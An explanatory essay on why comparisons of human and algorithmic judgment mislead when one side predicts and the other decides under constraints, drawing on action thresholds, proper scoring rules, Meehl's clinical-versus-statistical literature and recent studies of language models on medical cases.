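# Unfair comparisons between human and automated judgment when they do different jobs

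## Predicting an outcome and deciding what to do

Since the 1940s, researchers have compared human judgment with formulas, and later with computer models, on the same cases. The human may be a doctor, a judge, a professional forecaster or someone who checks an AI system's work. A typical study scores both sides against a right answer and reports which did better. Hospitals, courts and companies can use such results when deciding whether to give a task to software or keep it with people.

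In these comparisons, the model and the person often had different jobs. The model estimated what was true or what would happen. The person had to choose what to do about it, perhaps with too few beds or too little time, under legal duties, and knowing that one kind of mistake would do much more harm than the other. An evaluator who counts how often each was "right" treats the person's choice as a guess about the facts. Simple arithmetic shows that the better decision can then score as the worse prediction.

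### The two jobs

A prediction is an estimate of what is or will be the case, and its score depends on how close it comes to the truth. A decision under constraints is a choice of action within limits of time, capacity, law or money, and people judge it by its consequences. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) argue in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* that it makes no sense to ask whether a decision is accurate, because there is no "ground truth" for it to match. For example, a bank's estimate that an applicant will repay a loan can be accurate or inaccurate, but its decision to refuse the loan can only be good or bad, given what the bank wanted and what happens to the applicant.

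A probability alone does not settle a decision. Deciders also need to know which actions are open to them and the payoffs, meaning how good or bad each action would be under each outcome. Whether a 20% risk of a tumour warrants surgery depends on how bad the surgery is and how bad an untreated tumour would be. A surgeon with no free operating theatre also faces a different decision from a colleague who has one, even if they agree on the risk of a tumour.

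Predicting is also a kind of choosing, since a forecaster has to pick an answer. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, build this into their definition of a decision problem, which has an uncertain state of the world, a signal that carries some information about it, a set of possible actions, and a scoring rule that assigns a value to every action in every state. Prediction is the case in which the action is stating a belief. The scoring rule distinguishes predicting from deciding what to do, because it determines what an action means. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30% has not forecast rain. If the day stays dry, taking the umbrella may still have been the best choice available, and an experimenter who marks it as an error has scored the person by a rule that the person was not following.

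Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of people making decisions with help from AI. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that the human decisions were flawed in some way, but only 10 of those 39 studies gave participants enough information, in at least one version of the experiment, to work out the best decision.

### The action threshold

The simplest decision is a choice between acting and waiting when some condition is either present or absent. Manski (2017), in *Improving Clinical Guidelines and Decisions under Uncertainty*, considers a doctor who can treat a patient aggressively or keep the patient under surveillance. Treatment is better if the patient is ill, and surveillance if not. Treatment affects how badly the patient fares, but not whether the patient has the disease.

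Write p for the probability of illness. Let F be the loss from acting needlessly, which is how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without it. Let M be the loss from failing to act when needed, which is how much worse off an ill patient is without treatment than with it. A doctor who treats risks a false alarm, with an expected loss of (1 − p) × F. A doctor who waits risks a miss, with an expected loss of p × M. Treating is at least as good as waiting when

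p × M ≥ (1 − p) × F

and collecting the terms in p gives

p ≥ F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. It depends only on the ratio of the payoffs. The threshold is one half if the two errors are equally bad, and one tenth if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

F and M are each the difference in cost between two outcomes. A table in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* assigns a cost of 95 to an undetected disease, 15 to a detected and treated one, 5 to an unneeded intervention, and 0 to leaving a healthy person alone. A treated disease still has a cost, so M is 95 − 15 = 80. F is 5 − 0 = 5, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

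Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, trace the formula to two papers by Pauker and Kassirer, from 1975 and 1980, and note that Elkan derived it again in 2001 for machine learning, where it is called cost-sensitive learning. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives the doctor one more option, a diagnostic test that carries some risk, and this produces two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, order the test if it is between the two, and treat without testing if it is above the higher one. The right action for a patient may therefore change when a test becomes available, even if the probability stays the same.

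Lending works the same way. In the loan example that Scantamburlo and colleagues use, the bank's threshold depends on its profit from a repaid loan, its loss on a default, and what it could earn by investing the money elsewhere. Suppose these are 10, 90 and 2. The bank should then lend only to applicants whose chance of repaying exceeds (90 + 2) / (10 + 90), or 92%. If a higher interest rate raises the profit to 20 without affecting repayment, the threshold drops to about 84%. The bank would then accept an applicant with an 88% chance of repaying, whom it would previously have refused, even though the model's prediction is the same.

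Thresholds used in practice can be very far from one half. A US guideline on breast cancer, which Dominitz and Manski discuss, recommends annual surveillance for women whose predicted five-year risk is below 1.7% and some form of preventive treatment for women above that. By the formula, this threshold implies that failing to treat a woman who needs treatment is about 58 times as bad as treating one who does not. Dominitz and Manski could find no explanation of the number in the guideline's documentation, and they think it odd that it doesn't vary with a woman's age or other illnesses. They also write that the cut-off of one half, which is usual in machine learning, is a convention that is well justified only when both errors are equally bad and the prediction model is correctly specified.

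### A thousand patients

Suppose a doctor and a model assess the same 1,000 patients, and both give 600 of them a 5% risk of a disease, 300 a 20% risk and 100 a 70% risk. These probabilities are correct, so 30 patients in the low-risk group turn out to be ill, 60 in the middle group and 70 in the high-risk group, 160 in all. A miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so acting is justified when a patient's risk is above 10%.

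The model's job is to predict who is ill, and it labels as ill everyone whose chance of being ill is above 50%. The doctor has to decide whom to treat, and treats everyone above 10%. The table counts a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 9, and includes three other policies for comparison.

| Policy | Labelled ill or treated | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: label as ill above 50% | 100 | 30 | 90 | 88% | 840 |
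| Doctor: treat above 10% | 400 | 270 | 30 | 70% | 540 |
| Doctor with only 200 treatments | 200 | 110 | 70 | 82% | 740 |
| Treat everyone | 1,000 | 840 | 0 | 16% | 840 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 160 | 84% | 1,440 |

The model is 18 percentage points more accurate than the doctor, so it would be fair to report that it classified patients better. But if a hospital treated exactly the patients the model labels as ill, the total harm would be 840, compared with 540 if it followed the doctor. That is no better than treating everybody without making any predictions. Treating no one is by far the most harmful policy in the table, yet it is also more accurate than the doctor.

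The model is still as good a predictor as the doctor, because their probabilities are the same. Anyone who applied the 10% threshold to those probabilities would make the same decisions as the doctor and incur the same losses. The problem is the 50% threshold, which identifies who is more likely ill than not but ignores the payoffs.

Now suppose the hospital has only 200 treatments. The best available plan is to treat all 100 high-risk patients and 100 of the 300 in the middle group. This leaves 110 false alarms and 70 misses, at a cost of 740. The other 200 patients in the middle group go untreated although their risk is twice the threshold, and 40 of them are ill. The doctor estimated each of these patients' risk at 20%, the same as before the limit, but a researcher who read the records without knowing about the shortage might conclude that the doctor had underestimated the risk for those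 40.

When the number of treatments is limited, adding more can help even if prediction doesn't improve. Each further treatment, up to 400, lowers the total cost by 1. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* considers a planner with limited resources and gives conditions under which expanding access does more good for the money than making the predictor more accurate.

The example assumes that treatment helps every ill patient equally. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, stress that this assumption often fails in public programmes. The people most likely to come to harm without help may not be the ones who would benefit most from it. When the number of places is fixed, ranking people by risk can therefore select different people from ranking them by the expected effect of helping them, and even a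 model that predicts risk perfectly does not provide the second ranking.

### Scoring the probabilities themselves

A yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a 51% risk from a 99% risk. To measure prediction on its own, a researcher can ask both sides for probabilities and score those. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while one who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

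In the example, the doctor and the model necessarily have the same Brier score, 0.0975, and a shortage of treatments doesn't change it. But if an evaluator has only the doctor's actions, and reads each treatment as a forecast of 100% and each non-treatment as a forecast of 0%, the doctor's score becomes 0.30. The model's labels, read the same way, get 0.12.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, that is, a score that a forecaster does best on by reporting true beliefs. The proof is short. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the score the forecaster expects is

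p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster has no control over the last term, and the squared term disappears only when q equals p. Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome is essential because, with the plain gap, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a score of 0.42 from reporting 70% and a better score of 0.30 from reporting 100%, and so would have a reason to exaggerate. Hullman and colleagues point out the further advantage that beliefs reported under one proper scoring rule can be scored under another without being misread, which is not true of actions.

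*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) describes a result from the 1960s that links the Brier score to decisions. Apart from a constant factor, the score is the average loss to people who act on the probabilities, taken over every possible action threshold with equal weight. Accuracy reflects the loss at a single threshold, one half. The Brier score is therefore a reasonable summary when the eventual users and their payoffs are unknown. It is less suitable when they are known, because it gives weight to thresholds that no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues suggest averaging over only a plausible range of thresholds, and medical statisticians often use net benefit, which is calculated at one chosen threshold.

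Common practice differs from this. Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024, using a language model to help classify them. Accuracy was the most common measure at every conference except the one on health, and proper scoring rules were rare at all three.

### When better probabilities help

A better Brier score does not necessarily improve any decision. Dominitz and Manski show that an error in a probability does harm only if the estimate and the truth fall on opposite sides of the threshold at which the decision changes. The size of the harm then depends on how far the true probability is from that threshold, not on how far the estimate is from the truth.

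Among the thousand patients, a large prediction error can do less harm than a small one. Suppose the model puts the high-risk group at 20% when the truth is 70%. The Brier score rises from 0.0975 to 0.1225, but with a threshold of 10% and no shortage, every patient still gets the right treatment. Suppose instead that the model puts the middle group at 9% when the truth is 20%. The Brier score rises only to about 0.101, but 300 patients now fall just below the threshold, and the loss from acting on the estimates rises from 540 to 840.

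An error that did no damage when there were enough treatments can do a lot when there is a shortage. With only 200 treatments, the model that puts the high-risk group at 20% cannot separate those 100 patients from the 300 in the middle. If the hospital drew 200 names at random from the 400, its expected cost would be 990, compared with 740 under the correct probabilities.

None of these difficulties arise if the probabilities are correct. One party can then estimate the risks, and another, who knows the payoffs, can set the threshold. Dominitz and Manski prove that this division of labour loses nothing, whatever the payoffs are. Their proof does not cover misspecified models, for which the best threshold may differ from F / (F + M). Someone has to search for that threshold with the particular model and use in mind.

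The decider also has to apply the threshold, and can do this wrongly even with a good estimate. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six small language models on 200 cases drawn from 20 datasets in fields such as medicine and finance. They asked each model for a probability, then presented the same evidence again with the costs of the two possible errors and asked for a probability and an action in one answer. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their actions contradicted the probability in the same answer. The probabilities also shifted once the costs were included, although the evidence was identical. Prompting the models to reason step by step reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% in three of the six models. Further training on worked decisions reduced them again, though less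 reliably when the costs were presented in an unfamiliar form.

These models were small enough to run on local hardware, and more capable models seem to have less of this weakness. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), the strongest model tested stayed close to the decision rule in its instructions, and weaker models departed from it progressively further. Still, a more accurate probability is of little use if the person or machine making the decision acts against it half the time.

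### How a comparison goes wrong

A person and a model working on the same cases can have different jobs in at least five respects.

- Their targets may differ, as when a care programme looks for the patients in greatest need and its software, in a case that Liu and colleagues describe, predicts future medical bills because billing records are what the institution has.
- Their payoffs may differ, as when a doctor fears a miss nine times as much as a false alarm and the study counts each as one error.
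- They may have different information, since a clinician can take account of a patient's heavy drinking or an aunt's cancer, both of which Manski finds missing from the standard US calculator of breast cancer risk.
- Their resources may differ, because a model can flag any number of patients while a ward has a fixed number of beds.
- They may differ in answerability, since a doctor can face a malpractice claim and, as Manski observes, can point to a guideline in defence, which is a reason to follow it even where the doctor's own estimate points elsewhere.

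The psychologists who compared experts with formulas from the 1940s onwards mostly studied how accurately each predicted outcomes. Manski objects that this leaves out the payoffs.

The mismatch makes the model look better than it is in the thousand-patient example, but it can also make people look better than they are. ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI released in early 2026, did badly in a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues that used written cases. Physicians agreed that the patient needed immediate emergency care in 64 of the cases. The system sent only about 48% of these to an emergency department, and wrongly sent about 10% of the other 512. These results seem to show that the system could not recognise an emergency.

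Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, reused the same cases and asked several models, including the one reported to underlie the service, for the probability of an emergency separately from the recommendation. Given one emergency and one non-emergency at random, the models assigned the emergency the higher probability 95% to 99% of the time. The original test had not specified how much worse a missed emergency is than a wasted trip. When the researchers told the underlying model that a missed emergency was five or ten times worse, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

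That explains much of the poor result, but probably not all of it. At the same rate of false alarms, the service caught fewer emergencies than the underlying model's probabilities would have allowed. Yamin and colleagues suggest this may be because the service weighed the two errors inconsistently from case to case. They could not test the service itself, because the version in the original study is no longer available and its instructions are not public. The reference standard, which is whatever a study treats as the right answer, was itself a judgment about what to do. It was the physicians' view of who should go to an emergency department at once, and it presumably reflected their own sense of how bad a missed emergency would be. The service had to match that judgment without being given the payoffs.

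## Experts and formulas predicting from the same file

Researchers were arguing about the fairness of such contests long before language models took part in them. The argument began in the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to predict which men would violate parole. Burgess listed 21 facts about each man, including his age, his type of offence and whether he had held a job, and gave him one point for each fact in his favour. According to Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, one of the 68 men with 16 points or more committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

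Prison psychiatrists had also classed each man as likely to violate parole, unlikely to, or uncertain. Burgess treated a score of ten or more as a prediction of success. The table shows how often each kind of prediction came true, according to Recht.

| Predictor | Predictions of success that came true | Predictions of violation that came true | Predicted every case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% | No |
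| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% | No |
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% | Yes |

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the study a little differently. In their account, it covered 3,000 men from three prisons, and the three psychiatrists did slightly better than the score at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. In both versions, a tally that any clerk could do did at least roughly as well as trained psychiatrists. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, which should have helped them, since a predictor who can skip the hard cases is usually right more often on the rest.

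Only about half of the men whom the score marked as likely violators went on to violate parole. A board that refused parole to all of them would have held roughly one man needlessly for every violator it kept in prison. Burgess wanted parole to be fairer and more liberal, but nobody could tell from these percentages whether keeping a violator in prison justified needlessly holding another man.

### Meehl's conditions

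Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected about 20 comparisons of this kind in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). The formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every one, by Grove and Meehl's later count. In this literature, a clinician is anyone who weighs the facts in their head, whether a psychiatrist, a parole officer or a member of an admissions committee. A formula is any fixed procedure that always gives the same answer for the same facts.

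Meehl's claim was narrower than its reputation suggests, covering only questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a student will pass or a prisoner will reoffend. Recht notes that Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. The expert and the formula must have the same data, and the winner is whichever is right more often over many cases.

The data can be of any kind, including a clinician's own impressions, because the comparison is only between ways of combining them. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a 1972 study in which pathologists examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that had no effective treatment when these patients fell ill. The pathologists rated nine features of each slide, then rated overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation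 to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their nine separate ratings predicted survival modestly well. The pathologists had noticed useful information but lost it when they combined their observations into an overall rating.

In a 1941 study, psychiatric staff predicted how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The formula was a 30-item scale that included some highly interpretive items, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or "oral" character. Grove and Meehl reproduce the accuracy figures for each of five outcome categories. Weighted by the number of patients in each category, these figures average about 81% correct for the scale and 45% for the staff. Staff also judged the outcomes at a meeting, which probably made their predictions look more accurate than they were.

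Researchers have often broken the rule about equal data, nearly always by giving the clinicians more. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation. The equation used an aptitude score and the student's high-school record. The counsellors had both, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview with the student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

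If clinicians have extra information and still predict less accurately than a formula, the result counts more strongly against them. Dawes and colleagues point out that when clinicians with extra information predict better, the formula might have won if it had been given the same facts. In a 1989 study of intensive care, doctors who had examined the patients themselves made better predictions than a scoring system called APACHE-II. A later version, APACHE-III, beat doctors' judgments at predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital.

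### The meta-analyses

In a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies, Grove and four colleagues counted a win only when formulas and clinicians differed by at least 0.1 on a standardised scale, which is about the difference between 50% and 60% correct. Formulas won in 46% of the studies, clinicians won in just under 6%, and the two were about equal in 48%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached similar results in 2006 for predictions by mental health practitioners. Of 48 comparisons, 52% favoured statistical methods, 10% favoured clinicians and 38% were about equal.

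The eight studies in which clinicians beat the formula had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find a field in which clinicians reliably did better, but found none. Training and experience made little difference. In most of the studies the clinicians had more information than the formula, and they never had less.

Nearly half of the studies in the larger meta-analysis were ties. Grove and Meehl suggest counting a tie in the formula's favour, because formulas usually cost less. Meehl once estimated that reaching a decision through a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Lower cost is a sensible reason to prefer the formula, but it isn't evidence that the formula predicts better.

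Most of the 136 studies concerned diagnoses or later outcomes, but some concerned treatment recommendations. A recommendation is a decision and has no ground truth to match. The overall shares do not separate these cases from forecasts.

### Early complaints of unfairness

Robert Holt, a clinical psychologist, argued in 1958 that clinicians and statisticians had not had the same chance to prepare. Statisticians had fitted their formulas to earlier cases with known outcomes. Clinicians often had to predict something they had never studied, such as success in a training course, with no chance to learn from their mistakes. Holt thought a fair test would let them study the outcome and try out their methods first. He returned to the subject in a 1970 article, asking in its title whether clinical psychology was worthwhile. He argued that such contests reveal little about the value of clinical work,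 most of which is not forecasting.

Holt was right that this is a handicap, but clinicians have it in ordinary practice too. Dawes and colleagues ask how many clinical psychologists check their diagnoses and prognoses against their clients' lives years later, and keep careful records when they do. A hospital can therefore learn something from an unprepared clinician's score about how well its present staff predict, but much less about how well they could predict with regular feedback.

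Other clinicians objected that they want to change what patients do, not predict it. Grove and Meehl reply that nobody can choose a treatment without believing it will make a good outcome more likely, and that choosing to do nothing also rests on a prediction. They are right, so clinicians cannot dismiss evidence of poor prediction as irrelevant to their work. But the argument doesn't show that predictions are all a good decision needs.

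Dawes and colleagues open with a study of parole in Pennsylvania from the late 1970s. Interviewers rated prisoners' prospects and recommended whether to release them. The board decided 743 cases, granting parole in about 85%, and followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one. About a quarter of the men it released failed on parole within a year. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted failure. Their largest correlation with it was 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A model with only three variables (type of offence, number of convictions and breaches of prison rules) did better, though its correlation of 0.22 was still weak.

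Dawes and colleagues consider the objection that the interviewers might still have been good at deciding whom to release. If the interviewers had correctly identified the most dangerous men and kept them in prison, those men would never have had the chance to prove them right. Dawes and colleagues reply "Perhaps", then complain that defenders of clinical judgment invent a new excuse for each study without offering data for any of these excuses.

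This reply is persuasive for the literature as a whole, since a different excuse for each of more than a hundred studies is hard to believe. It is weaker for Pennsylvania, where the board refused parole to about 114 men and nobody knows what they would have done if released. Although the comparison shows that the interviewers could hardly tell apart the men they had let out, it cannot show whether they were right about the men they had kept in, which was half of their job.

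### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for letting clinicians overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, and we then learn that the professor has broken a leg and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick to the 84%. A formula cannot include every rare fact of this kind, and there may be so many of them that together they affect a lot of cases.

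Grove and Meehl answer with simple arithmetic. Take a question with two possible answers. Let d be the share of cases in which the clinician and the formula disagree, and let r be the share of those disagreements in which the clinician is right. They score the same on all the other cases, so

clinician's hit rate − formula's hit rate = d × r − d × (1 − r) = d × (2r − 1).

Overriding the formula improves accuracy only if the clinician is right in more than half of their disagreements. Clinicians who have the formula's facts rarely have a better hit rate than the formula, so they cannot usually be right that often. Grove and Meehl think that cases as clear as the broken leg are rare in psychology. Anyone can see a hip cast and knows what it prevents, but a parole officer with a hunch that a prisoner has had a change of heart can't be sure that the change is real or that it predicts what the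 prisoner will do.

Grove and Meehl also admit a gap in the argument. Many disagreements arise because the clinician weighs ordinary facts badly or inconsistently, without having noticed anything special. These mistakes could outweigh a smaller number of good exceptions. If so, telling clinicians to stop making exceptions would make their predictions worse, because the good exceptions would be lost and the other mistakes would remain. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement.

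In a few experiments, people saw the formula's answer and could try to improve on it. They did worse than the formula alone. In one experiment, subjects had to say which of two baseball players had won an award, and the researchers told them that the player whose team finished higher in the standings had won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have given 14 correct answers. Subjects who knew a lot about baseball and subjects who did not both averaged fewer, and the knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they used the rule less. Manski recounts that Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that clinicians find too many exceptions and might gain an advantage by overriding formulas less often. Later research used court records to study overrides by bail judges.

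For predictions, an expert makes too many overrides if fewer than half of them are right, because they then lower the hit rate. For decisions, the threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a formula labels 100 patients healthy, a doctor treats them anyway, and 40 of them are ill. The doctor has made 20 more errors than the formula. But if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the 40 misses the doctor avoided would have done six times as much harm as the 60 false alarms. At that ratio, treating patients whom the formula labels healthy reduces harm if more than one in ten are ill, while sending home patients it labels ill does so only if more than nine in ten are healthy. A count of right and wrong overrides doesn't reflect this difference.

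### What hit rates leave out

Manski accepts that this research casts serious doubt on clinicians' ability to predict. But he argues that it does not show that patients would do better if doctors followed guidelines instead of their own judgment, and gives three reasons.

Psychologists tested only half of what a decision requires. They compared how accurately clinicians and formulas judge the chance of illness, but not how accurately they judge what the possible outcomes are worth to a patient. A doctor may be worse than a formula at estimating the risk of cancer but better at finding out how much a particular woman dreads surgery. The meta-analyses contain no evidence on whether doctors or formulas are better at the second task.

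Manski also observes that most of the studies collected yes-or-no answers, which reveal little about the probabilities behind them. A forecaster who considers both kinds of error equally bad will say "yes" at any probability above 50%, but one who considers a miss much worse than a false alarm may say "yes" at 15%. A researcher who has only the answers cannot tell whether a forecaster estimated the probability badly or estimated it well and had a low threshold for saying "yes".

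Manski's last reason is that an inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right action, as it did for some of the thousand patients. A formula that predicts more accurately than clinicians may therefore not lead to better decisions. But this does not show that the clinicians decided just as well, because we cannot tell from a hit rate which of their errors were harmless.

Studies of medical diagnosis can show how much this matters, because many report misses and false alarms separately. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found 31 studies that tested doctors against published diagnostic rules on the same patients, with 46 comparisons in total. The rules missed a similar share of diagnoses to doctors in 36 comparisons, a larger share in eight and a smaller share in two. In nine of the 36 comparisons with similar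 misses, the rule raised fewer false alarms. In both comparisons where the rule missed fewer diagnoses, it raised more false alarms, so no rule did better than doctors on both measures.

This looks much less favourable to formulas than the meta-analyses do. Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences came from different thresholds. One of their studies, from 2008, covered 8,138 emergency patients with a possible pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), of whom 561 had one. The researchers counted a patient as low-risk if the doctor's estimate was below 15%. The competing rule, PERC, clears a patient only if none of its warning signs is present. The approximate numbers below follow from the error rates Sanders and colleagues report.

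| Method | Embolisms missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, 15% cut-off | 160 | 2,350 | 69% |
| PERC rule | 20 | 5,680 | 30% |

The doctors were more than twice as accurate, but the rule caught about 140 more embolisms. It also raised about 3,330 more false alarms, or 24 for each additional embolism, so it is the better choice only if missing an embolism is more than 24 times as bad as testing someone needlessly. These figures don't show which was better at judging risk, because the doctors might have done at least as well as the rule with a lower cut-off.

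Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies in their review to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. The studies also measured doctors' judgment in different ways. Just over half used an estimate of risk, eight used a diagnosis, and six used what the doctor intended to do or actually did. The review therefore groups predictions and decisions together as clinical judgment.

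### Does scoring by averages decide the winner?

Recht accepts the evidence but criticizes the contest itself, calling it "a rigged game". He argues that once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average success, the best method has to be a statistical one.

The argument is short. Suppose N people each have a file x, and everyone with the same file must get the same prediction, p(x). Let n(x) be the number of people with file x, and let q(x) be the share of them for whom the event happens. Let S(p, 1) be the penalty for predicting p when the event happens, and S(p, 0) the penalty when it does not. Grouping people by their files gives

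average penalty = Σ [n(x)/N] × { q(x) × S(p(x), 1) + [1 − q(x)] × S(p(x), 0) },

where the sum runs over all the different files. The predictor can make each term in curly brackets as small as possible without affecting the others. The best prediction for a file therefore depends only on the penalty and on q(x), the rate among people with that file. With the Brier score it is q(x) itself. If 30% of the men with a certain record violate parole, nobody who sees only the record can do better on average than to say 30% for each of them.

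Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of measure determines the best procedure. The derivation is correct, but it doesn't prove that formulas win almost by definition. The rates q(x) are known only afterwards, so a real formula has to use estimates from earlier cases. With 21 yes-or-no facts there are more than two million possible files, and Burgess had data on only 3,000 men, too few to estimate a rate for each file. He added up the points instead, and the algebra doesn't guarantee that such a crude method would predict as well as a psychiatrist.

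The derivation also does not apply to clinicians who know more than the formula. Extra facts divide people into smaller groups, so the best possible average score with them is at least as good as the best without them. Clinicians had this advantage in most of the studies, yet they rarely predicted better than the formula. This is an empirical finding about how people combine information, not a result guaranteed by the choice of measure.

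Averages are also better suited to decisions than Recht's phrase suggests. The penalty S can measure the loss from an action as well as the error of a forecast, and Recht allows for this. With the losses from the thousand-patient example, the same algebra gives the doctor's 10% threshold again. Many comparisons are unfair because they use the wrong penalty for the job, and a researcher can correct that while still scoring by averages.

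Some clinicians reject averages altogether, arguing that each patient is unique. Grove and Meehl ask them to imagine a mad dictator forcing a prisoner to play Russian roulette with a choice of two revolvers, one holding one live round and the other holding five. The prisoner will play only once, but would still be foolish to ignore the odds. Recht's worry is better founded where it concerns aims that the penalty leaves out. He notes that doctors and judges often consider benefits that the evaluation omits, and a formula that minimises the average penalty won't account for them.

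### Before a formula decides

In the task Meehl defined, an expert and a formula use the same facts to predict which of a short list of outcomes will occur. A well-made formula does at least as well as the expert, and often better, a result that has held up for seventy years. These comparisons tested only prediction, so anyone who wants to let the formula decide has to supply whatever else the decision requires.

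Someone must first say how harmful each kind of error would be and predict what would happen under each available action. The formula also has to work where and when people use it. Recht warns that such formulas lose accuracy as populations change, and that medical risk scores may go without revision for decades. Manski adds that the psychologists questioned clinicians' judgment but did not examine the predictions behind medical guidelines in the same way. Those predictions often rest on trials that excluded patients with more than one illness, whom doctors see every day. A guideline may also use fewer facts about a patient than the doctor knows. For women at risk of breast cancer, Manski concludes that nobody knows whether following the guideline or leaving the choice to doctors leads to better care.

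The best evidence comes from trying the formula in the decision itself. The psychology department at the University of Oregon did this with graduate admissions. Robyn Dawes had found that a simple formula would have screened out 55% of the applicants the committee rejected and none of those it accepted. Before relying on the formula, Dawes told the committee that the screen was in force, but secretly passed along applicants who had failed it and seemed to have some special strength. His colleagues did not notice, and none of them rated any of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. The test showed that the department could avoid a great deal of reading without changing whom it admitted. It could not show whether the committee was admitting the right people, because the committee's own choices were the reference standard.

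In medicine, researchers can randomly assign doctors or patients to care with or without a diagnostic rule. Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of the effects of care*, found 27 such trials, covering 14 conditions. In most of them, the main outcome was a decision about the patient's care, which is direct evidence of whether a rule changed what doctors did but only indirect evidence of whether patients were better off. The reviewers judged most of the trials to have a high or uncertain risk of bias on at least three of the six points they checked.

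## Written medical cases: models against doctors

In most studies that compare language models with doctors, both read a written description of a patient and answer questions about it, and graders mark the answers against a key. Meehl's contests had a short list of possible answers, so anyone could see who was right. Today the answer is often free text, such as a list of possible diseases or a plan of tests, and researchers have to decide how many marks each part earns. Their marking scheme defines the job, and doctors who answer as they would for a real patient may be doing a different one.

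In April 2026, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues published *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* in *Science*. The study, which drew wide attention, tested OpenAI's o1 models from late 2024 in six experiments and reported that they outperformed doctors in all of them.

| Experiment | What earned marks | Model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 difficult published cases | Correct diagnosis anywhere in a list | 78% | Lower, on the 101 cases that doctors had also tried |
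| 20 teaching cases, in four stages | Full marks for written reasoning | 78 of 80 | 28 of 80 (senior), 16 of 72 (trainees) |
| Five management cases | Points for items in a plan | 89% | 34% |
| Six diagnostic cases | Points for diagnoses, evidence and next steps | 97% | 74% |
| Five probability cases | Closeness to a reference probability | Usually closer | Usually further off |
| 76 emergency patients, on arrival | Correct or very close diagnosis among up to five | 67% | 55% and 50% |

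Only the emergency experiment tested doctors alongside the model. For the other five experiments, Brodeur and colleagues took the doctors' scores from earlier studies. The results are also less uniform than they look in the table. In the six diagnostic cases, the model's estimated lead was 20 percentage points, but with so few cases the uncertainty range ran from just below zero to 41.

### Emergency patients

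Brodeur and colleagues chose 76 patients at random from a Boston emergency department and gave o1 and two senior doctors the same text from each patient's record. The model and the doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses for three points in each patient's visit. Two other doctors marked the lists without being told who wrote them, and could rarely guess.

| Point in the visit | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
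|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse, on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After an emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

This was a fair comparison of predictions, because the model and the doctors had the same information and the same limit on the length of their lists. The model led the better doctor by nine patients at triage and eight after the first assessment, but by only two on admission. The marks are somewhat uncertain, since the two graders initially agreed on only 54% of them.

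Nobody in an emergency department has this job at triage, however. The nurse decides how soon a doctor must see the patient. Doctors then decide which tests to run, what to treat at once and whether the patient can go home. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions are often "centered around triage, disposition, and immediate management and not diagnostic accuracy". (Disposition means where the patient goes next.)

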